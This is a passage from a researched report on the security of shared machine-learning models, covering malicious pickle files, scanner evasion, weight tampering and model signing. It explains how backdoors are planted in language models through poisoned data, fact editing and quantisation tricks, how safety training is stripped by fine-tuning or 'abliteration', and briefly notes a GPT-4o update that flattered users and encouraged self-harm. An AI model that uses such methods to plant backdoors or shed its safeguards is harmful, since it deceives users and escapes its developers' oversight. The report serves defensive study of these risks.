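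The thirteen weights in PyTorch's small network would take up 52 bytes, at 4 bytes each. The header would place the eight numbers of "l0.weight" at bytes 0 to 32, "l0.bias" at 32 to 40, "l1.weight" at 40 to 48 and "l1.bias" at 48 to 52. The loader copies each range into an array of the right shape. The format has no way to fetch or call a function. It also cannot hold the architecture, so the user has to get that elsewhere.

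Several other formats fall between pickle and safetensors:

| Format | What the file holds | Can loading run the file author's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding any Python object | Yes, by design |
| Keras | A description of the architecture in JSON, and weights | Yes, unless a "safe mode" is on, and that mode has had flaws |
| ONNX | Calculations from a fixed list of operations, and weights | Unlikely, though outside libraries can add operations |
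| GGUF | Weights and settings in a fixed layout | Not by design |
| Safetensors | Named arrays of numbers | Not by design |

Keras, a library for building neural networks, recreates each layer from its name in the model file's JSON text. One type, the Lambda layer, can contain Python code, and Keras's safe mode is meant to block that code. GGUF, a file format that dates from August 2023, is popular for running language models quickly. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in it.

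Researchers disagree about whether attackers can inject code through ONNX, a format developers use to move models between libraries. Casey and colleagues list it among the formats that allow this. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, consider it unlikely because an ONNX file can only use a limited list of operations. Kellas and colleagues say that some of those operations could be abused in particular settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack.

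### How common malicious files are

Attackers upload malicious models to public sites. According to Kellas and colleagues, files on Hugging Face have contained code meant to identify the victim's machine, steal log-in details or open a connection that lets the attacker type commands. One search of about 760,000 models there found 91 malicious ones (about one in 8,000), and another found 14 among 12,793 (about one in 900), according to Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) in *ShadowPickle*.

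Digregorio and colleagues note that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. These issues are not necessarily attacks. For *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in popular repositories, the folders in which developers publish models, and found that all 21 were harmless. They also inspected 685 pickle files that had no scan result and found no attacks. Someone who downloads only well-known models therefore runs a small risk per file, though one bad file is enough to compromise a machine.

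### Why pickle files are still around

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. The share was 9.3% in Qin and colleagues' sample of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two shares are not directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of every age and identified formats by file name, which can mislead, while Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories and checked the doubtful files. The figures suggest that most new models avoid pickle but many older pickle files remain in use. One pickle file in the newer sample, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

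Casey and colleagues studied how developers reacted to safetensors by examining 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated the format and whose owners had updated them in 2024. Of the 418 updates that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% kept the old PyTorch file, so software that loads the old file is still exposed.

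The tool sends the owner a proposed change to approve. Across some 35,000 repositories, owners had left 83.5% of these proposals open and accepted 13.9%. Casey and colleagues suspect that owners distrust the tool or the format. But anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners may have ignored a stranger's request or abandoned the repository. Acceptance also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

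The team then read 418 online discussions and found interest in the format's security but also a lot of trouble with loading and converting files. One developer valued safetensors mainly because it loads faster. Others reported that their models failed to load or performed worse after conversion. The team took this as a sign that the format might affect the weights. Faulty conversion seems a likelier cause, since a correct safetensors file stores the same numbers as the original, and the tool's developers noted that weights shared between layers need special handling.

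Developers have largely settled on safer formats for large language models. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in safetensors. But Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three that included an extra pickle file with the training settings. A model released in a safe format can therefore gain a risky file when someone adapts it.

### Scanners

The first widely used defence was to scan files on the sites that host them. A scanner reads the pickle instructions without running them, and typically checks the functions they refer to against a list of dangerous functions, safe functions, or both. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most serious result.

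Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below leave out files that a scanner could not read:

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |

PickleScan's perfect detection rate overstates its ability, because it could not read seven of the malicious files. It also raises many false alarms. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, close to the higher of the two rates found on Hugging Face, PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless files along with the malicious one, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Similarly, Hugging Face labelled about a third of the scanned pickle files in Qin and colleagues' popular repositories "caution".

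Scanners do worse against attacks designed to escape them. Liu and colleagues identified 22 ways common AI libraries load pickle files, and existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them. They also found 133 risky functions that an attacker could use, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues reported a new type of attack that evaded ten scanners 63% of the time.

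The researchers were looking for gaps, so these results don't estimate how many real malicious uploads go undetected. Scanner makers can also close a gap once they know about it. When Pradhan and colleagues tested one of Liu and colleagues' files on eight scanners, six caught it. Still, an attacker can test a file against public scanners before uploading it, so a clean result does little to rule out a careful attacker.

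### Restricted loading

PyTorch instead limited what a pickle file can do when it loads. Its restricted loader still follows the instructions in the file but can fetch only the classes and functions on a short list, which covers what ordinary weights need, such as arrays of numbers and basic Python types. PyTorch introduced the loader in version 1.13, in November 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6.

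Some legitimate models need functions that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a file that the loader would refuse. PyTorch then displays an error message explaining that the user can turn off the restriction or add the missing function to the list. The message warns users to do either only if they trust the source, but it also shows a user in a hurry how to get around the protection. Some libraries turn off the restriction for all their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so because its own models need unlisted functions.

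The restricted loader has also had flaws. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, a malicious file could run commands in version 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restriction on. Version 2.6 fixed this and made the restriction the default.

Another flaw became public in January 2026. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes how a specially made file could corrupt memory and possibly run code in PyTorch versions before 2.10. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) explains that the loader had not properly checked the file's instructions or its description of the stored data. This was a parser bug, a mistake in the code that reads a file. A loader can have such a bug even if it blocks calls to dangerous functions.

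It is unclear whether attackers can still get past the updated loader. Pradhan and colleagues report that one of their attacks does, and believe it is the first. But Qin and colleagues, writing three months later, say that nobody has found an exploit built from the functions on PyTorch's list.

### A separate list for each library

PickleBall, published in August 2025, tries to block attacks without blocking so many legitimate models. It gives each library its own lists, assuming that the library's source code shows what its models need. The tool starts from the class of model the user expects and finds the types of object the model can contain, then the types inside those, and so on. It produces a list of things the file may fetch and a much shorter list of functions it may call.

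The source code does not always show every kind of data a program uses, because Python programs can add new kinds while they run. So if a file refers to something that is not on the list, PickleBall inserts an inactive placeholder and stops only if the program tries to use the placeholder. This lets a model load even if it contains, say, an unused record left over from training.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, while PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 62.3%. Both rejected all the malicious models. Making the list for each library took about 14 seconds, and checking files against it added about 2% to loading time.

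PickleBall blocked 51 harmless models, 44 of which belonged to two versions of YOLO, a popular family of image recognition models. Most of those 44 failed because the files and the source code used different names for the same component, a mismatch that looks fixable. PickleBall's developers also had to adapt the source code of five libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them.

The perfect rejection rate calls for some caution. When Qin and colleagues later checked the malicious files, one turned out to be harmless. More importantly, nearly all the files came from earlier searches of Hugging Face and were not designed to defeat PickleBall. An attacker who knew which functions PickleBall permits could try to combine them in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

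Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, scans files for how they use a function as well as which function they name. It traces the instructions without running the risky ones, then gives the relevant part to a language model to judge. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. With a small OpenAI model, however, it missed 24 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations that would have done no damage.

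### What a pure-data format leaves open

Another defence is to switch to a format that stores only data, though this may not make the others unnecessary. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, loading a file in the safetensors format cannot run arbitrary code. In April 2026 the format moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026), which also hosts PyTorch, the library that made pickle the standard.

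Some formats that avoid pickle can still let a model file run code. Digregorio and colleagues found three flaws in Keras and three in Skops, a Hugging Face format for models built with the scikit-learn library. Each flaw let a malicious file run code on loading, although the makers of both formats had presented them as safer to load. Both formats describe models in JSON text and turn names in that text into working Python objects, so their safety depends on checking every name correctly.

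In one especially simple Keras flaw, the library silently ignored safe mode if a user turned it on and opened a file in an older Keras format. Google's security team at first declined to fix this and said it no longer considered safe mode a reliable security barrier, because "models are code". The Keras developers did fix it, and the other five flaws also have fixes. But Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer ones.

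The researchers also uploaded their test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

Such labels affect how people judge risk. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had shared or loaded models. Of these, 44 worried that a file might run code when Keras's safe mode was off, but only 8 did when it was on. The sample is too small to represent the whole field, but the result suggests that a reassuring name can make people less careful than the actual protection justifies.

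Safetensors is much simpler than Keras or Skops, and according to Kellas and colleagues it has passed independent security audits. Its loader still has to handle files that contain false information about their own contents, such as a block of weights listed as extending past the end of the file. A 100-megabyte limit on the header prevents an attack in which an enormous header uses up the computer's memory. The format's simplicity leaves fewer places for parser bugs, but it cannot guarantee that every program that reads the format is free of them.

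A model stored in a safetensors file also needs code for its architecture. Digregorio and colleagues point out that storing the weights separately therefore only moves the question of trust to the code. If a well-known library already includes that code, the user does not have to trust anyone new. But if the architecture is unusual, the code may come from the same unknown publisher as the weights, and running it is as risky as opening a malicious pickle file. PyTorch Hub, a tool for loading models from the code-sharing site GitHub, downloads and runs the publisher's loading code without scanning it.

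The weights themselves can also be harmful. Someone could train a backdoor into a model, so that it misbehaves only when its input contains a chosen trigger, and save the model as a valid safetensors file. A restricted loader or a scanner that looks for dangerous functions would not detect the backdoor, because the file contains only numbers.

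## Altered weights, and how to check a file

Tampering with weights means deliberately changing a model's numbers, or the training that sets them, so that the model does something its users do not expect and would not accept. An employee who plants a hidden behaviour during training has tampered with the model, even if nobody touches the file afterwards. Publishing a quantised model is not tampering if it is labelled as quantised, because the change is disclosed. Nor is it tampering when a faulty disk changes the weights by accident.

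Someone who downloads a model may want to know whether the file has changed since publication, who vouches for it, and whether the model is harmless. To check for changes, the user can compute the file's hash and compare it with the publisher's. But as *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out, a matching hash doesn't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes". A digital signature shows who vouches for the file. The publisher makes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Neither check tests whether the model is harmless.

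A signature on a quantised file does not connect it to the developer of the original model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains why with the case of a volunteer who plants a backdoor in an open-weight model, quantises it and signs the result. When a user downloads the backdoored file, the hash matches because nothing changed on the way, and the signature is valid because the volunteer did sign it.

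Something similar happened with ordinary software in December 2024, when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a project that publishes image recognition software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first malicious releases came from the project's real release system and carried valid signed statements of their origin. The attackers used a stolen access code to upload a later batch, which had no such statements. This difference helped investigators tell the two batches apart, but checking for a signed statement would not have protected anyone who installed the first batch.

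### Editing a single fact

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company's demonstration, *PoisonGPT*, used ROME, a method researchers had developed for changing individual facts in a model.

ROME treats one block of weights, W, as a lookup table. When the model reads about a subject, earlier layers turn the text into a list of numbers, k. The block then returns Wk, which contains what the model associates with that subject. To replace this with a new answer v, an editor can use

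W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For the chosen subject, W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For an input x orthogonal to k, kᵀx is zero, so the added term disappears and the output stays the same. Real inputs overlap with k a little, so the full method adjusts the formula to change the outputs for common inputs as little as possible.

The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's. This is unsurprising because ToxiGen has no questions about the Moon landing. A general test averages over many questions, so it is a poor way to find one altered answer.

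Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. A user who required EleutherAI's own signature would have rejected the file, but one who accepted any valid signature could still have been fooled. Mihai Maruseac leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In an interview on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), he says that several uploaders offer Llama models on Hugging Face, but only one is Meta. Others are security researchers demonstrating that a familiar name is not enough.

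### Backdoors planted in training

An attacker who can add to a model's training data can plant a backdoor by including enough examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, however much clean text was in the training data.

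Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, they took a small network that reads handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and labelled 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. They then tested the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned.

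| Data added to the poisoned set | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Without the patch, the network trained on the added 0s to 4s classified at most 0.3% of the test digits as 7, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed very little. The patch almost always worked on 0 to 4, with or without the extra data, so in this experiment the clean pictures spread an existing backdoor to other digits.

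In an experiment with a language model, poisoned data created a backdoor only when the team added clean data. The team told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no words, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

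The team's explanation is that, in the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name. In a simplified statistical model, the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the behaviour with the trigger. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and p = 5,000, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The team chose the constants for illustration, so the similarity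 to the measured 0% and 72% does not confirm the formula.

The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. This rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the training examples were clean.

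A company that checks a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore approve a batch that creates a backdoor once mixed with other data. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and did not test pre-training. With 50,000 or more poisoned lists, a second language model learned the German backdoor without any clean data.

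### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

In quantisation, many different weights round to the same number. With the scale of 0.0652 from the earlier example, every weight between about 0.098 and 0.163 becomes 2. An attacker can use this slack to publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues did this in three steps:

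1. Fine-tune the model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code.
2. Quantise it, and work out for each weight the range of values that would round to the same number.
3. Train the full-precision model to behave well again, while keeping every weight within its range.

The published file then passes tests, but anyone who quantises it with the expected method gets back the misbehaving model.

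The second step is harder for the popular GGUF formats, because the software searches for a good scale for each small block of weights, which makes the ranges hard to calculate exactly. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the same group instead used the difference between each weight and its rounded value to estimate how far the weight could move. They attacked three language models in nine GGUF formats. In the strongest results, the quantised models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision ones, inserted content of the attacker's choice 85.0 points more often, and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often.

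Hashes and signatures do not protect against this attack, because the user completes it by quantising an intact file. Testing the quantised model as well as the original is a better defence, if the tests cover the hidden behaviour. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising could disrupt their 2024 attack.

### Faults in memory and in the chip

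An attacker can also change the weights after a computer has loaded them, without altering the file. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. In the bfloat16 format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.14 into roughly 5 × 10³⁷. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar used a single flip on an Nvidia graphics card to cut an image model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. Damage on that scale is easy to notice, and error-correcting memory can repair single flips. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues point out that Rowhammer is also unreliable and requires access to the machine while it is running.

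Their own attack splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker changes the model so that up to three of its neurons, the small units that make up a network, produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. A hidden circuit on the chip monitors a few bits of those values. When the values cross a threshold, a second circuit changes the model's final scores so that the attacker's chosen answer gets the highest one.

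On three standard sets of images (handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs), the attack succeeded every time, and accuracy on ordinary images barely fell. On a chip without the added circuits, the same model gave correct answers even when the trigger was present, so testing the model alone would not reveal the attack. The circuits increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01%.

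The attacker has to control the design or manufacture of the chip and know which model it will run. Amgain and colleagues studied custom chips for small devices and left out the general-purpose graphics chips that run most large language models. They acknowledge that such attacks on AI chips have not been widely observed. The threat is most plausible for a buyer, such as a military, that orders special hardware from a supplier it cannot fully trust.

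### What testing cannot rule out

Amgain and colleagues report that the best current defences often detect conventional backdoors in image models. Maruseac's claim that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it, is therefore a little too strong. But the sites where people get their models do not routinely run such checks. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, noted that Hugging Face's scanners did not check for attacks on the weights.

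In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a dishonest contractor hired to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a backdoor that the client cannot feasibly detect. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

One way to alter a model uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. A contractor adds a component that reads part of each input, such as the least significant digits of the pixel values, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the contractor's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the normal one. Because the contractor has the secret key, they can add a valid signature to any picture by making tiny changes to it. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the clean and altered models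 differ. However, someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from a client who sees all the weights and training data. It applies to simple networks whose first-layer weights are random and never change during training. The contractor draws these weights from a distribution that looks normal but has a pattern along one secret direction. Nudging an input in that direction flips the model's answer. In one version of the proof, distinguishing this distribution from a normal one is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of modern cryptography relies on these problems being hard.

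Both results would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve the underlying problems. The stronger result does not apply to today's language models, because training changes all their layers. The paper proves that no test can detect every possible backdoor, so passing a test cannot guarantee that a model is harmless. The backdoors attackers actually use may still be detectable.

A client may still be able to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. The client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the contractor used them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) shows how to remove a backdoor's influence without finding it, but only if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern. Users of a large language model still have to rely partly on who made it and how, so signatures matter even though they do not test the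 model.

### Signing a model, step by step

A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker needs to change only one. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files, which many publishers leave unsigned when they sign the weights. Signing and checking the whole package would have prevented the attack.

OpenSSF's Model Signing specification, or OMS, therefore covers all the files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, describe the process:

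1. The publisher computes a hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. The publisher puts the file names and hashes in a list, signs the list, and stores the signature in a separate file next to the model.
3. The user checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
4. The user computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the signed list.
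5. If everything matches, the user loads the model.

Changing one weight changes the hash of its file, so step 4 fails. If the attacker also edits the list, step 3 fails, because making a new signature requires the publisher's key.

A thief who steals a publisher's signing key can sign any file in the publisher's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how publishers can sign models without keeping a long-term key. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links that account to a new key for just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore, a free signing service, records the signature and certificate in a public log. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, and a company can watch the log for models signed in its name without permission.

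CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. Even then, signing may be too late, because the model can be altered during training. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, from which training then resumed. Signing each checkpoint could have exposed the change, but a signature on the finished model would still have been valid.

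### Checking at the point of use

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examines what happens when a company's servers fetch a model automatically. A signature check can fail to protect them in several ways:

- An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The server has to refuse unsigned models, not just models with a bad signature.
- An attacker can substitute an older model from the same publisher, whose signature is still valid. The server has to check the model's name and version as well.
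- Another program on the same server can alter the files between the check and the loading.

The check need not take long. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, in 37 minutes. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, but computing it afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read everything from the disk again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow for models of a terabyte or more if developers repeat it at every stage of their work. The two findings are compatible because Kliukovkin's disk was slow enough for the processor to keep up, which may not be true of the fast storage in a large data centre.

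### Matching a quantised file to its original

Many people run a quantised file made by someone other than the developer, so the developer's signature does not apply to it. They could check such a file by quantising the signed original themselves and comparing the hashes. This works only if they repeat the original quantisation exactly.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. The original weights and the calibration data used to guide the rounding were available for up to 148 of them, but none recorded the compiler settings and type of processor used, which can also affect the rounding.

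The published descriptions leave out only a little of the information needed to reproduce a file. The team tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories and succeeded with one using the descriptions alone. After they added the exact format of each block of weights and one compiler setting, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor. In a separate test, a compiler setting that made two types of processor produce matching results had no measurable effect on the model's quality. Publishers could therefore make most new files checkable with little extra effort or loss of quality.

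An exact match proves only that nobody tampered with the weights during quantisation. If the original contains the kind of trap that Egashira and colleagues built, quantising it without tampering will still produce the harmful model.

### Who signs, and who checks

Signing was almost unknown on model-sharing sites a few years ago. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. OpenSSF's signing tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025, and several large publishers have adopted it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its models in its online catalogue since March 2025, before version 1.0 came out. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing data and models, has worked with OpenSSF on signing models at upload and checking them on its servers. AI/ML WG (2026), a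 quarterly report from OpenSSF's working group, also names IBM and the Canadian developer Cohere as adopters, although IBM still describes its signatures as experimental.

Checking signatures lags behind signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that checking was still a manual step when servers download a model. Google (2025) hopes that the libraries developers use to train and run models will sign and verify them automatically, but in July 2026 Maruseac still described checks on loading as something for the future. Until then, most of the benefit goes to users who know that a signature exists and check it.

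OpenSSF is also planning a second version of the format. A model may pass through many stages, each with its own signed claims, such as a test score or a statement that one model is a quantised version of another. The working group wants to put these claims in a single file instead of dozens. It has not settled on a design, partly because someone could delete an inconvenient claim from a simple list without invalidating the others.

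### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For an AI model, it can include the training data, the model it was based on and the software it needs. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a developer writing as ralphbean distinguishes this inventory from a signature and a build record. The signature identifies the publisher and protects the files, while the build record describes how the model was made. Developers can sign all three. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for software inventories, now have versions for AI.

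Companies can use these lists to enforce rules automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a group of servers that refused a correctly signed model because its bill of materials listed a licence that the rules did not allow. Searching the lists from many models could also speed up the response to an incident, for example by finding every model trained on a poisoned dataset. People now often have to piece the lists together from spreadsheets after training, so OpenSSF wants to generate them from signed records made during training.

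A bill of materials is only as reliable as the information its author enters. CoSAI treats every entry as a claim by a named party, and leaves users to decide whom to trust and to withdraw that trust from anyone found to have lied. An honest list can also omit something important. For example, none of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires a publisher to link a quantised file to its calibration data. A developer who does not know that a dataset is poisoned will also list it like any other.

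## Further training by whoever holds a copy

A valid signature shows that a model file is the one its publisher signed, but it does not stop people from changing their own copies. Many people download open-weight models to do this. A hospital, for example, can train a model on its own records without sending those records to another company. People can also remove a model's safeguards, the training or filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

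### What a holder can do and a customer cannot

The developer of a closed model can filter out dangerous questions and answers and ban people who misuse the service. The developer cannot enforce these controls on a copy on someone else's computer, whether it was stolen or openly released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can easily disable filters released along with the weights.

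The remaining safeguards are in the weights, which the holder can also change. They can fine-tune the model, edit its weights directly or merge it with another model. They can also alter its internal calculations while it runs. If an attempt ruins the model, they can go back to the original file and try again as many times as they like, with no provider to notice the failures.

The developer also can no longer repair the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside tests showed that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which according to Casper and colleagues has more than 3 million downloads a month.

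### Why changing a model costs so little

Anyone who fine-tunes a model starts with the knowledge of language, facts and reasoning it gained in pre-training. Removing safeguards takes especially little training because the model usually has the relevant knowledge already and only has to learn to stop refusing. Teaching it biology or programming from the beginning would take much more.

Even teaching a model something it does not know takes little compute compared with pre-training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, then tried to teach some of them biology that the training data had left out. Their longest attempts used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% as much text, and took 17 hours on two data-centre chips.

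A common shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) further reduces the hardware needed. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each block. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can write the correction as the product of two thin blocks, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, which together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The optimiser keeps running averages only for those numbers, so the training fits on a much smaller machine.

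Laws that use computing power as a threshold can miss further training that removes a model's safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing the safeguards takes too little computing power to count as significant.

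### Evidence that safeguards come off

Gomes recounts that in 2023 Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. The method also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing and generating text. Editing the weights can remove that direction without any training, which users call "abliteration".

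These studies used different models, attacks and measures, so it was hard to tell whether some models resisted attack better than others. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most harmful result. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied. Results counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

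All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, started at 0.64, so it had little safety training to remove. For 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was fine-tuning based on the tricks people use to talk chatbots out of refusing. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 against 0.84.

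Without the limit on lost ability, the search for the highest harm score could produce a version of Qwen3-8B that answered everything but whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model would be of little use to anyone planning an attack.

In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no harder to change. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights to 0.93 and the version with 8 billion to 0.83. Hossain and colleagues did not test models with hundreds of billions of weights.

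A convincing answer can still be wrong, so a harm score does not show how much a model would help an attacker. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore estimated dangerous ability as

D = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons or cyberattacks, and compliance measures how readily the model answers openly harmful requests. D is accuracy multiplied by compliance, and the "safety gap" is the increase in D when someone removes the safeguards. Suppose a small model answers 30% of the test correctly and a large one 75%, and removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. The gap is then 0.27 for the small model and 0.675 for the large one.

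The team measured Llama and Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and the gap did widen with size. The formula overstates the danger of weak models, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy, so the real difference between small and large models is bigger than the measured one. If developers keep releasing more capable models with the same kind of safeguards, people who remove those safeguards will gain more from each new release.

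Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has made. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Uploaders choose these tags, which do not show how capable the models are or what people use them for. But Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

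### Training a model to resist tampering

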